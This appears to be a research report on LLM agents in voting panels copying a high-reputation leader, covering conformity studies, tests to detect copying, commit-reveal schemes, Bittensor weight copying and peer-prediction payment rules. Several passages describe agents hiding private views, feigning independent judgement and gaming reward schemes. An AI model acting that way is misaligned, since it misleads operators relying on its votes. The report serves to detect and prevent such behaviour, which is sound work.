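If every agent records a private vote before it sees any others, the operator can count how many later switch to the leader's answer. Agents' public positions can differ greatly from their private ones. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) created groups of 20 agents and gave 16 of them a private objection to a policy. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of those agents failed to oppose the policy in a group discussion.

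The prompts told the objectors that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to support the policy. Removing both statements lowered the range only to 52–92%. However, the scoring counted neutral remarks as conforming, and the scenarios were about opinions, with no right answer. The experiment shows that agents can hide an assigned view, but it doesn't measure how often they would abandon a factual judgement of their own.

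Agents also change their answers without any influence from peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the causes by giving each agent the same question again in three separate sessions. The agent reconsidered alone in one session, saw its peers' answers in another, and saw both their answers and their reasoning in the third. They used five GPT-4o agents on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, which gave 5,200 cases.

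| Cause | How the agent behaved | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random instability | Changed its answer when alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 |
| Conformity | Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing only answers | 960 | 295 | 349 |
| Persuasion | Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 |

In another 1,687 cases the agent never changed, and 143 fitted no category. The remaining changes in the table went from one wrong answer to another. The agent conformed in 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which it kept its answer when alone.

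An operator who only counted changed answers would mistake much of the instability for copying. When agents saw only their peers' answers, they changed 2,436 times, and in 55% of those cases the agent had also changed when alone. Instability ranges from 12% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% with Qwen3-Plus. It also depends on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test, 8.8% of answers changed when the prompt asked the agent to answer again, and 16.7% when it asked the agent to reconsider. The comparison with the agent alone must therefore use the same model and nearly the same prompt.

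The categories are less certain than their names suggest. Each session ran once, so an agent that kept its answer when working alone might have changed it by chance in another run, which would inflate the measured rate of conformity. Adopting an answer after reading reasons also doesn't prove that the reasons were good. One test used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 65% of the time when a peer only asserted it, and 78% of the time when the peer added text that didn't help solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the answer less often with the added text.

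*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) found that a model may be reacting to the answer itself rather than to whoever gave it. Six small open models gave up 10.3% of their correct answers when asked to check them. When the prompt repeated a wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone, they gave up 66.5%. Attributing it to a panel of experts raised this to 79.4%. To measure the leader's influence, an operator therefore needs a condition in which the leader's answer appears without a name or score.

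### The leader-swap test

The methods described so far can't fully separate copying from shared training. Even a follower that switches from its private vote to the leader's answer may simply run on a similar model and reach the same answer when it thinks again. An operator who controls what agents see can rule this out by choosing the leader's displayed vote at random. The displayed vote is then unrelated to any model's training or the difficulty of the question, so if followers' votes still correlate with it, the display must be influencing them.

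For a yes-or-no question, suppose a follower copies the leader's vote with probability c and otherwise votes on its own, choosing yes with probability q. It votes yes with probability c + (1 − c)q if it sees the leader vote yes, and (1 − c)q if it sees the leader vote no. The difference is exactly c, so the operator can measure the copying rate without knowing the right answers. With 200 questions in each condition, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points.

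1. Use practice questions or copies of the agents, so that false votes cannot affect real decisions.
2. Toss a coin to choose the leader's displayed vote. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) used a similar design, in which the answer attributed to friends, experts or other models was right half the time.
3. Hide the other followers' votes. Otherwise, a follower that never looks at the leader may still move because it copies a peer that does.
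4. Run each question in a fresh session, as in the earlier test of reputation. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) likewise used agents without memory, to isolate the effect of a label.
5. Repeat the test with the same votes but no name or score. The difference is the effect of the leader's identity and reputation.

The operator can also swap the name and score shown beside the leader's vote with those shown beside an ordinary agent's, without changing the votes. If followers in the nine-agent panel copy whichever agent is shown with the high score in half of their votes, their agreement with the real leader falls from 81% to 62%. If they agree with the leader only because they run on the same model, their agreement stays the same.

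Label swaps have had clear effects in experiments. Del Giudice and colleagues gave agents false labels for one another's model families, and the agents grouped themselves by the false labels in all 12 experiments. They did not group by family in any of the 12 experiments without labels. The labels showed family rather than reputation, and the tasks had no right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) is closer to mirror voting. Models conformed to a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when its members had no stated identity and 23.5% of the time when they had a safety credential. When the majority explicitly lacked the credential, conformity fell by about ten points.

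A follower that moves towards the displayed vote may have checked the question again instead of copying. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) had people of different standing challenge models' estimates in an audit. Models that changed their estimates treated the challenger's standing as a reason to recalculate. Neither a peer nor a chief financial officer had any effect on one model, Astra. To tell checking from copying, the operator can use questions with known answers and compare moves towards right and wrong votes, as in the earlier test of reputation.

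The test can miss copying if the random vote is so implausible that followers ignore it, or if they recognise that they are being tested. It also can't detect identities that vote alike because one owner controls them, since they follow the owner's instructions and not the display.

### Reading an agent's internal activations

An agent that changes its vote may still hold information that supports its old one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such information in the activations (the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer) of four open-weight models. They used questions that depend on an unstated fact, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer Madrid, the model must work out that the country is Spain, but the word "Spain" never appears.

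The agent first answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou applied a "Jacobian lens", which uses the model's activations to estimate which words it is close to producing. They checked whether the unstated fact was among the top 100 words and compared it with an unrelated fact.

| Model | Agents that gave in | Original fact found more often than the unrelated one | Same, with the agent's first answer hidden |
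|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 points | 25 points |

The last two columns cover only agents that gave in. When their first answer was hidden, the models could still work out the original fact from the question alone, even as they gave the peers' answer. Hiding the first answer also changed how often they gave in. With Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose from 8% to 89%. In a comparison of private and public votes, agents should therefore see as much of their own earlier answers as they do in the real system.

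A high reading is evidence that the agent still represents the fact behind its old answer, but not that it still believes that answer. A low reading means little, because readings fell to nearly zero in three of the four models when a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer, even though nobody had tried to persuade them.

The method needs access to a model's internals, and it worked only on facts the model already knew, which were 3% to 9% of those tested. The agents faced pressure from a unanimous majority, so their response to a single high-reputation leader remains untested. Ni and Zou also had copies of each model debate freely. After one round, a vote using the answers that the agents' activations favoured was less accurate than a vote on their stated answers for all four models, for example 71% against 76% with Qwen3.5-4B.

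## Keeping votes and names hidden until all have voted

The most direct way to prevent mirror voting is to hide every vote until all the agents have cast theirs, because a follower cannot copy a vote that it can neither see nor predict. The procedure must also stop agents from changing their votes late and from dropping out once they know how the others voted.

### Commit-reveal

In a commit-reveal procedure, each agent commits to a hidden vote, and the agents reveal their votes only after all of them have committed. The procedure relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find a second text that gives the same string.

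1. The agent decides how to vote.
2. Its software generates a salt, which is a random number too long to guess.
3. The software joins the vote, the salt, the agent's identity and the question's number into one text, and publishes the hash of that text. This is the agent's commitment.
4. At a fixed deadline, the system stops accepting commitments.
5. Each agent publishes its vote and salt. Anyone can now recompute the hash and check that it matches the commitment.
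6. The system counts the votes that match and penalises any agent that committed a vote but did not open it.

Ordinary code should handle the second and third steps, because a language model's choice of a "random" number is often predictable.

Without the salt, a follower can uncover a yes-or-no vote by computing the hashes for "yes" and "no" and checking which one the leader published. Longer votes, such as lists of scores, are harder to guess, but Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) points out that the same list would always give the same hash. A copier could record old hashes and recognise any vote that came up again.

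A follower can copy a vote it cannot read if the hash doesn't include the agent's identity. It submits the leader's commitment as its own, waits for the leader to open it, and then publishes the same vote and salt, which pass the check. If the hash includes the leader's identity, the check fails for anyone else. *TRUST* (2026), a proposed network of AI auditors, uses commit-reveal to stop auditors from copying the majority, but its published formula hashes only the vote and the salt. A follower could therefore copy votes this way unless the software also rejects duplicate commitments.

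The deadline separates committing votes from opening them. Without it, agents that commit late could see votes that others had already opened before choosing their own.

The penalty for not opening a vote matters because the last agent to open its vote already knows the result. If agents lose reputation for a losing vote but not for an unopened one, they will open only winning votes. An owner with two identities could commit one to yes and the other to no, then open whichever had won. An unopened vote can also change the result, since one member of the majority in a five-to-four split can produce a tie by not opening its vote. The penalty for not opening a vote should therefore be at least as large as the penalty for losing. In *TRUST*, an auditor that doesn't open its vote forfeits its stake for the round.

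### When a coordinator is enough

An operator can hide votes just as well by having a trusted coordinator collect them and withhold them until the deadline. Johnson treats the two methods as interchangeable, as long as no reviewer can see another's vote from the same round before casting its own.

If one company runs all nine agents and is the only user of the result, a coordinator is simpler and just as good. It asks each agent the question in a separate session, then combines the answers. The main risk is that the software adds each reply to a conversation that the next agent reads, accidentally revealing the earlier votes.

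Outsiders who must rely on the result have less reason to trust a coordinator. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), which had language models judge one another's answers, notes that nobody can verify an operator's claim to have run a blind test. A dishonest coordinator could show the leader's vote to favoured agents or alter votes after the fact. With commit-reveal, the coordinator never holds a readable vote before the deadline and can't change one without breaking its match with the commitment. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) uses commit-reveal in such a setting, where evaluators from different organisations score language models and might otherwise copy one another's results.

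Commit-reveal proves that each vote was fixed before the official opening. It doesn't prove that the agents kept their votes to themselves.

### Leaders that disclose their votes

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, analysed this weakness on the Ethereum blog in 2015. He began with open voting, where everyone has a reason to wait and see how others vote. As a result, all the votes would arrive at the last possible moment, and whoever assembled the final block of transactions would control the result. Commit-reveal removes the advantage of waiting, but a voter can still show others its vote and salt before the deadline. They can confirm that the disclosure is genuine by checking both against the published hash.

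Letting voters replace their commitments doesn't stop them from credibly disclosing their votes early. Buterin notes that a voter could lock up money in a contract that returns it only if the vote stays the same. A leader that wants followers, or is paid to attract them, can therefore still show them how it will vote.

Buterin proposed making it risky for an agent to disclose its vote. After the commitments are in, anyone may bet that a particular agent will vote for a given answer. If P is the share of all voters who choose that answer and N is the size of the bet, the agent pays the bettor N × (1 − P) if it votes as predicted. Otherwise, the bettor pays the agent N × P. A bettor who knows nothing special about the agent breaks even on average. If 70% of voters choose yes, a bettor who has seen the agent's yes vote wins three coins on a ten-coin bet. An agent that discloses its vote therefore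 risks the recipient betting against it anonymously.

Buterin saw two problems with this. People could blackmail voters by threatening to force them into risky bets, and they could profit from any voter whose information sources were well known. The second problem is worse for a leader, because voters can also lose by being accurate. In a large group whose members are right 70% of the time, someone who knows the right answer can bet ten coins that an 80% accurate leader will choose it, and gain one coin on average.

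UMA, an oracle that settles disputed questions for prediction markets, makes much stronger claims for hidden votes. *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) describes its process, in which voters have 24 hours to commit hidden votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. An answer wins if it gets more than half of the vote, and only those who chose it earn a reward. UMA argues that this prevents bribery and collusion because nobody can confirm how a voter voted until it is too late.

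Buterin's analysis shows that hiding votes doesn't rule out bribery, because a voter can prove its vote early by disclosing the salt, and a briber can also wait for the votes to open and pay afterwards. UMA's record doesn't show whether hiding votes helps. UMA reports more than 55,000 resolved questions, but 98.2% of them were not disputed, and only disputed questions go to a vote. The record therefore includes at most about 1,000 votes, and UMA doesn't compare them with open voting. Hiding votes prevents a voter from copying a stranger who doesn't want to be copied, but it can't prevent copying that the leader helps to arrange.

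### Johnson's simulation

The largest reported benefit of concealment comes from Johnson's simulation of a shared knowledge base. Its 100 agents followed programmed rules, and no language models took part. Johnson ran it with two populations:

| Type of agent | Behaviour | Moderate adversity | High adversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Votes according to the entry's true quality | 40 | 25 |
| Lazy | Approves everything | 15 | 10 |
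| Malicious | Manipulates votes | 10 | 20 |
| Broken | Fails now and then | 10 | 10 |
| Strategic | Games the system within its rules | 10 | 15 |
| Sycophant | Agrees with the highest-reputation voter | 10 | 10 |
| Adaptive | Builds trust and then exploits it | 5 | 10 |

Each run had 1,000 entries, half of them good, 30% mediocre and 20% bad. Five reviewers voted on each entry, and the system weighted their votes by reputation. Reputation depended mainly on agreement with the weighted majority, and the simulation reversed 15% of these signals at random to represent real-world noise. Johnson ran every version 30 times and then removed one component at a time.

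Precision is the share of accepted entries that were good. Recall is the share of good entries that the system accepted.

| Version | Precision, moderate | Recall, moderate | Precision, high | Recall, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.994 | 0.807 | 0.973 |
| Votes visible | 0.744 | 0.996 | 0.721 | 0.983 |
| No reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.971 | 0.738 | 0.906 |
| Simple majority | 0.791 | 0.971 | 0.740 | 0.903 |

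Making votes visible lowered precision by 8.2 points under moderate adversity and 8.6 under high adversity, more than removing any other component did. It also left the protocol less precise than a simple majority vote. Johnson concludes that designers should hide votes before they work on anything more complicated.

The effect is surprisingly large for a population where only one agent in ten is a sycophant. This is partly because the panels are small. If the system drew five reviewers at random, 42% of panels would include at least one sycophant. A single copier does a lot of harm in a group of five because the agent it copies then has two of the three votes needed for a majority. If all five agents are right 70% of the time when they judge for themselves, one copier lowers the panel's accuracy from 83.7% to 78.4%, and two copiers lower it to 70%.

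Averaged over all panels, that comes to a loss of about three points, but the loss in the simulation was larger. With about 500 good entries, Johnson's figures imply that the system accepted roughly 105 substandard entries when votes were hidden and 171 when they were visible. Wrong acceptances and rejections together rose from about 11% of entries to 17%. Copying within panels probably explains less than half of that increase.

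Reputation may explain some of the rest, since copying also raises the leader's score, which gives its later votes more weight. When votes were visible, panels accepted many more substandard entries and rejected slightly fewer good ones, so they were more lenient as well as less independent. The sycophants may have copied leaders that approved too much, or they may have approved less when they had nobody to copy. Johnson doesn't say how sycophants vote when votes are hidden, so we can't tell how much of the 8-point gain came from stopping the copying and how much from whatever the simulation made them do instead.

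Johnson also tested the protocol on Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. Johnson replayed 202,315 ratings of 1,670 notes and compared the results with the platform's own decisions. Johnson says concealment had no effect. Agreement was 98.9% with concealment and 99.1% without it, a difference of about three notes.

Johnson's explanation is that raters couldn't easily see one another's ratings. A replay couldn't have shown a benefit anyway, because hiding a rating after everyone has voted doesn't change what anyone saw beforehand. Better evidence that concealment helps language models comes from experiments on the models, such as those in which visible votes gave early answers an advantage.

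### Weight copying on Bittensor

Bittensor has tried to stop copying in a network where real money is at stake. The network is divided into markets called subnets, where machines called miners do a task and validators score their work. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) explains that the network combines the scores into a stake-weighted median, the value with half of the validators' staked tokens on either side. The network pays validators less the further their scores are from this consensus.

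Suppose three validators with equal stakes give a miner 0.30, 0.34 and 0.41. The consensus is 0.34, so the network cuts the 0.41 to 0.34. The validator that gave 0.41 gains nothing from the excess, and it has less to give to other miners because each validator's scores must add up to a fixed total. The validator that gave 0.30 loses part of its reward for this miner. A copier that waits to see these scores and then submits 0.34 avoids both losses.

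Copying the consensus lets a validator avoid the small differences from it that an honest validator's scores nearly always have. According to Learn Bittensor, many large copiers earned more for each token staked than any honest validator, without paying for evaluation. Copying one respected validator, which is mirror voting in the strict sense, also works but earns less because, as Bittensor's *Weight Copying* explains, it matches a single opinion instead of the average.

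Opentensor, the organisation behind the network, proposed commit-reveal in May 2024. The network must eventually publish scores to show that payments are fair, but if it hides them for long enough, a copier has only old scores to work from. Opentensor proved that copying then pays less than honest work in a case where the right scores change at random every round.

Opentensor also tested the idea on historical data from 30 subnets by adding an artificial copier that held 5% of the stake and always submitted the latest visible consensus. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay (1.2 to 22.8 hours, depending on the subnet) pushed the copier's return below the median validator's. On the other 10, no delay that Opentensor tried was long enough.

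Copying remained worthwhile even on the 20 subnets. A validator that stops working can hand its stake to an honest one, which by default keeps 18% of the resulting rewards as a fee. An idle validator therefore earns more by copying as long as copying brings in more than 82% of an honest validator's return. The copier's return never fell that low on any subnet, and on five it levelled off at about 95%.

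Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (July 2024) proposed an additional measure called "liquid alpha", which adjusts how quickly validators build up a claim on each miner's rewards. It shortened the delay needed on eight subnets, in two cases from 15 scoring periods to seven. In a small simulation, it cut the copier's share of rewards by about a quarter when a miner's performance changed sharply. When performance changed only slightly, it cut the share by 6% at first but helped the copier from the eighth round on.

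The first versions of commit-reveal on Bittensor also had no penalty for validators who didn't open their scores. According to Bittensor's guide *Commit Reveal*, updated in August 2026, validators could wait for others to open their scores and then decide whether opening their own would help them. The current version encrypts the scores so that nobody can read them until an outside network publishes a key at a set time. The blockchain then opens them automatically, so validators can no longer choose whether to open them.

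The remaining weakness is that old scores are often still accurate. If the best miners this week were also the best last week, last week's consensus is a good guide to this week's, and Learn Bittensor says that nothing can then prevent copying. It advises subnet owners to set tasks that require miners to keep improving. That might be good for the network, but it means changing the task to protect the vote. Longer delays can also cause a new miner to lose its place before anyone can see its scores.

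Later reports don't show that copying has become unprofitable. In August 2025, TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quoted a staking firm's claim that the difference in yield between copiers and other validators was now "negligible". If so, copiers no longer earn more, but they still earn about the same for much less work. The article also said that commit-reveal would become the default for new subnets, but a year later Bittensor's guide still listed it as off by default.

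Others have tried to make voters do the work themselves. Taostats' *Weight Copying* reports that some subnets have begun to deny suspected copiers access to data. Inference Labs' *Proof of Weights* proposes that validators prove cryptographically that they ran the scoring program. A simpler check for the operator of a language-model panel is to read the agents' tool logs. In the code-library vote, the logs would have shown that eight agents never opened the maintainers' website.

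Any panel that votes repeatedly on the same question faces the Bittensor problem. Suppose the nine-agent panel checks every week whether the library still receives fixes, and followers can see last week's votes. If the right answer changes with probability s each week, the leader's vote from last week is right this week with probability 0.8 − 0.6s. Copying it beats a follower's own 70% accuracy unless the answer changes in more than one week in six. If the agents voted independently, last week's majority is an even better source, worth copying unless the answer changes in more than 26% of weeks. The operator should hide past votes as well as current ones, or at least hide them until the question has changed.

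### Removing names from arguments

When agents need to see one another's arguments, for instance because one has found evidence the others missed, the operator can still hide who made each argument. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested a version of this with five language models on four sets of questions. Each agent saw its own previous answer and one peer's answer, and then answered again. The normal prompt labelled the two answers as the agent's own and another agent's, while the anonymous prompt showed both without labels and in random order.

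Compared with the anonymous version, labels shifted agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The largest shift was in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. When it disagreed with a peer, it switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time with labels and 51% without them. The rate without labels was close to half partly because both answers came from copies of the same model, so an agent that couldn't tell which was its own had no reason to favour either.

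Anonymity reduced harmful answer changes more than helpful ones. With the same model and questions, it made agents that had been right 64% less likely to end up wrong after meeting a wrong peer, but made agents that had been wrong only 15% less likely to correct themselves after meeting a right peer.

The group's accuracy hardly changed, however. Choi and colleagues argue that this is expected, because removing a label adds no new evidence. The experiment's design also matters, because if two copies of a model disagree and each adopts the other's answer, the group is as accurate as before. Deference to a single leader doesn't cancel out like this, so anonymity could help a panel with a leader more than it helped here.

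The experiment doesn't test that directly, because its labels distinguished an agent from its peer and carried no reputation. In the nearest test, some agents had the role of a doctor and others the role of a general assistant. Anonymity reduced the rate at which agents adopted a peer's answer by about a third for both roles, from 52% to 35% for the doctor and from 64% to 43% for the assistant. Both roles were about 80% accurate on the medical questions, so agents had no good reason to prefer the doctor. Choi and colleagues leave open what happens when one agent is much better informed. Hiding its name would then also hide useful information, although the operator could still weight its vote by its record.

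An operator that removes labels should keep the agent's own answer visible, because hiding it made one of Ni and Zou's models far more likely to conform to its peers. Even without names, a distinctive writing style could identify a leader. Rewriting every argument in the same style would hide this clue, but Johnson warns that summaries of a discussion can introduce their own bias.

### Hearing reasons without losing the first vote

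Agents that read one another's reasons before voting may correct mistakes or spread them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran experiments on diagnosing failures in teams of agents, including a system called RehabTeam. In RehabTeam, when agents read one another's assessments before voting, accuracy fell by 5.3 points with one model and 2.0 with another, and rose by 1.3 with a third. The conditions were separate runs, so these small changes could be due to chance. Unanimity rose much more, for example from 10% of cases to 62% with GPT-OSS 120B, so the agents looked far more certain without becoming more accurate.

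Johnson's protocol allows no votes until discussion ends, so early votes can't steer the discussion. Johnson also suggests that reviewers could form their own assessments before seeing anyone's arguments. The simulation can't show whether discussion helps, because it represents discussion only as a boost to participants' accuracy. Even with that boost, precision rose by just 0.1 and 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

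*HCP-MAD* (2026), a method for debate among language models, protects independence differently. It can add voters that answer the question without seeing the debate. It also tells the debaters to change an answer only if they find a specific error in their own reasoning. This should discourage blind copying, but it could also keep an agent from correcting a mistake that it has already overlooked once.

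The safest arrangement is to record a vote before the discussion and another after it:

1. Collect a hidden vote and a short explanation from every agent.
2. Share the explanations without names, scores or totals. An explanation usually reveals the vote behind it, so agents could still count how many peers support each answer. To prevent this, show one argument for each answer, however many agents chose it.
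3. Put the arguments in random order. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, visible counts drew all 13 models away from their independent choices, and sorting the list by those counts drew 12 of them further.
4. Collect a second hidden vote.
5. On questions with known answers, compare the majority before the discussion with the majority after it. Use the second vote for real decisions only if it is more accurate.

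This requires an extra round of answers, but it preserves the independent votes, so the operator still has the first count if the discussion makes the answers worse. Changes between the two votes also show which arguments persuaded the agents, and whether those arguments led them towards the right answer.

### Who may see the votes afterwards

People who rely on a vote may need to know which agents were wrong, and a permanently secret ballot makes that impossible. In Johnson's general account of the trade-off, publishing each vote lets outsiders check the result but exposes voters to pressure and retaliation. Keeping votes private protects voters' independence but makes them less accountable. Johnson's compromise is a ballot that publishes votes without names and lets each agent verify that the system counted its vote correctly.

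For software agents, the timing of publication probably matters more than the risk of retaliation. Once votes are published with names, followers can learn which agent tends to win and predict its next vote. A briber can also check that the agent it paid voted as agreed. But the operator needs named records to score the agents and look for copying. In most panels, it can keep those records itself and give them to an auditor on request, while the agents see only the final decision. If the public must be able to check individual votes, the operator can publish them after a delay, once they no longer help predict the next vote.

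## Rating and paying agents for independent judgement

Hiding votes makes copying harder, but votes can leak and followers can guess them. Whether followers gain from copying depends on what earns them reputation or payment. A system can reward an agent for agreeing with the outcome, for being right on questions with verified answers, or for what its vote adds to those already cast.

### Agreement and checked answers

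Many blockchain oracles reward voters for agreeing with the outcome. In *On Public Crowdsource-based Mechanisms for a Decentralized Blockchain Oracle*, Nelaturu, Adler and colleagues propose a system in which voters on the winning side share a bounty in proportion to their stakes, while voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes. Their analysis assumes that private opinions are independent and treats voters who share opinions as adversaries, so it doesn't cover a panel with a visible leader. In the nine-agent panel, copying raises a follower's agreement with the majority by 13 percentage points. If a losing voter forfeits as much as a winning voter earns, that increase is worth twice as much to the follower as it would be if losers forfeited nothing.

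The operator can reward accuracy instead by checking a sample of the answers. Suppose an agent is right 50% of the time when it guesses and 70% when it reads the evidence, and the operator checks one question in ten. Reading then raises the agent's chance of being rewarded by 2 percentage points (0.1 × 0.2), so it is worthwhile if the reward for a correct checked answer is more than 50 times the cost of reading.

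Rewarding agents for checked answers cannot prevent copying, however large the reward, because a follower that copies a more accurate leader scores higher than it would on its own and avoids the work of reading.

### What a vote adds

An agent's marginal contribution is the group's accuracy with its vote minus the group's accuracy without it. Removing one vote from the nine-agent panel leaves eight, which can tie, so we assume a coin toss settles ties. The ninth vote matters only when the other eight split four to four. In that case, it raises the group's chance of being right from one half to one if it is correct and lowers it to zero if it is wrong.

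When everyone votes independently, a given follower's eight peers split evenly on 12.3% of questions. The follower is right on 70% of those questions and wrong on 30%, so it contributes 0.123 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. The leader contributes 4.1 points.

A perfect copy settles every tie in the leader's favour. If only one follower copies, the other eight votes are tied with the leader right on 7.8% of questions and tied with the leader wrong on 4.5%. The copy therefore contributes half the difference, or 1.6 points. It contributes less if the leader is worse or somebody else already copies:

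| Situation | Follower uses its own judgement | Follower copies the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 80% accurate, nobody else copies | +2.5 points | +1.6 points |
| Leader 80% accurate, one other follower copies | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Leader 80% accurate, two others copy | +1.9 | −2.5 |
| Leader 80% accurate, four or more others copy | 0 | 0 |
| Leader 70% accurate, nobody else copies | +2.7 | 0 |
| Leader 60% accurate, nobody else copies | +3.0 | −1.6 |

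The first copy of an 80% accurate leader has some value because such a leader deserves more than one vote, but a second copy gives it too much weight. Once four followers copy, they and the leader form a majority, so the other followers' votes change nothing. Once five copy, removing any single vote leaves the majority intact, so every agent scores zero. Scoring by marginal contribution therefore discourages agents from starting to copy, but gives them no reason to stop once copying is widespread.

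The measure also lowers the leader's score when other agents copy it. The leader's vote is identical to its copies, so its contribution falls from 4.1 points to 1.6 with one copier and −0.9 with two. To avoid this, the operator can calculate contributions from votes that the agents cast before seeing anyone else's. The measure also needs many questions, because most votes don't change the group's result. After about 190 questions, the margin of error on a follower's contribution is still as large as the contribution itself.

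A more sensitive measure is how much a vote improves a probability estimate. The leader's vote alone justifies 80% confidence in its answer, and the average squared error of that estimate is 0.160. With an independent follower's vote, the confidence becomes 90% if the two agree and 63% if they disagree, and the error falls to 0.143. A copy adds nothing if the operator knows it is a copy. If the operator mistakes it for an independent vote, the error rises to 0.171, so the copier's contribution is negative. This measure still rewards an independent follower when everyone else copies, provided the operator combines the votes correctly.

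### Peer prediction

All of these scores except agreement require some known answers. Peer prediction is designed for questions whose answers nobody will learn. It pays each agent by comparing its report with other agents' reports, under a rule that makes honesty each agent's best choice if the others are honest.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues, whose method pays an agent according to how well its report predicts a randomly chosen peer's. The method works only if the two agents' evidence is statistically related. *Theorist Toolbox* describes a grading scheme that didn't meet this condition. The score didn't depend on the grader's own evidence, so a grader that always gave the same grade would do at least as well as an honest one.

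Honesty is also only one of several stable outcomes. If all agents always vote yes, for example, each report predicts the others perfectly and nobody needs to look at the evidence. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, address this with a "correlated agreement" rule, which subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. For yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

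1. Two agents each answer several questions, with at least one question in common. They don't know which ones they share.
2. Each agent earns 1 if they give the same answer to a shared question.
3. The system takes one agent's answer to a second question and the other agent's answer to a third. It deducts 1 if these match.

In one of their examples, the first agent votes no on question A and yes on question B. The second votes yes on B, no on C and yes on D. They agree on B, which earns each agent 1. The first agent's vote on A matches the second's vote on C but not its vote on D, so the average deduction is 0.5 and each agent receives 0.5. If both had voted yes on everything, the vote on A would have matched both C and D, so the deduction would have been 1 and each agent would have received 0.

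Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced the yes-or-no version in 2013. It can fail when there are more than two options and some are close together. For instance, if graders who would give an essay 1 or 2 out of 5 all report 1, they agree more often and earn more. Shnayder and colleagues remove this incentive by counting two different answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. They prove that no combination of strategies then pays more than honest reporting, and that ignoring the evidence pays nothing on average. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) points out that the designer must know which answers tend to occur together, although a system with many questions can estimate this from the reports.

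### Why agents that share a leader still get paid

The proof assumes that agents learn about each question only from their own evidence. If followers can see the leader's vote, they have another source, and correlated agreement pays them for using it. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, the leader is right 80% of the time and each follower is right 70% of the time:

| Two followers | Agree on the same question | Agree across different questions | Average payment |
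|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| One always votes yes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One copies the leader | 62% | 50% | 0.12 |
| Both copy the leader | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

A follower earns 50% more by copying the leader, even if its peer is honest. If both copy, each earns more than six times the honest payment, because their votes match on every shared question. The deduction doesn't prevent this because it penalizes agents that always give the same answer, and the followers' answers change with the leader's.

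Shnayder and colleagues discuss this weakness under the name "unintended signals". Students who grade essays could all judge them by length, for example, which is easier than judging quality and might produce more agreement. Honesty is safe if it pays more than agents could earn by reporting any other signal. In the nine-agent panel, honesty pays 0.08, while reporting the leader's vote could earn 0.50. Shnayder and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues recommended checking a random sample of reports against the truth instead.

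A clone group can earn the extra money without copying anyone. If two agents running on the same model are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 79% of questions and earn 0.29 each. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, proves that honesty is close to the best strategy in a large enough pool, even when agents start with different beliefs. But the proof assumes those starting beliefs are independent draws from one distribution, which is doubtful for copies of a single model.

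An operator that knows who the leader is can change the rule so that it doesn't pay for copying. The operator groups the questions by the leader's vote and makes comparisons only within each group. Among questions where the leader voted yes, a follower that copies always votes yes, so it earns nothing, like any other agent that always gives the same answer. Two independent followers still earn about 0.05 each. This doesn't help with clone groups, or with a leader the operator hasn't identified.

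### Asking agents to forecast the vote

Some systems ask each agent for its own vote and a forecast of how the others will vote. Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, the answer that gets more votes than forecast wins. Suppose 60% of a large panel votes "yes" on the code-library question, but the average forecast for "yes" is 75%. "No" wins because "yes" got fewer votes than forecast. The reasoning is that agents who find a less obvious answer often know that others will miss it, while agents who miss it expect everyone to agree with them.

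Copying can make this rule choose the wrong answer. If agents forecast 60% for yes and many then copy a leader that votes yes, yes might get 85% of the vote and win because it exceeded the forecast, whether or not it is right. Johnson also warns that such methods assume agents have informative beliefs about one another, which may not hold for language models with similar training.

Cai, Irtija and colleagues, in *Truthful Decentralized Blockchain Oracles*, use forecasts to decide whom to pay. A weighted majority still settles the question, but each agent's payment depends on the sum of two scores:

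- The forecast score compares the agent's forecast with the vote of one randomly chosen peer. If q is the forecast share of yes votes, the agent scores 2q − q² when the peer votes yes and 1 − q² when the peer votes no.
- The information score is 1 minus the squared difference between the agent's forecast and the average forecast of others who cast the same vote.

The system pays the agents with the highest totals, including those on the losing side. Cai and colleagues prove that an agent maximises its expected score by reporting its vote and forecast honestly, if the others are honest and all agents start from the same beliefs.

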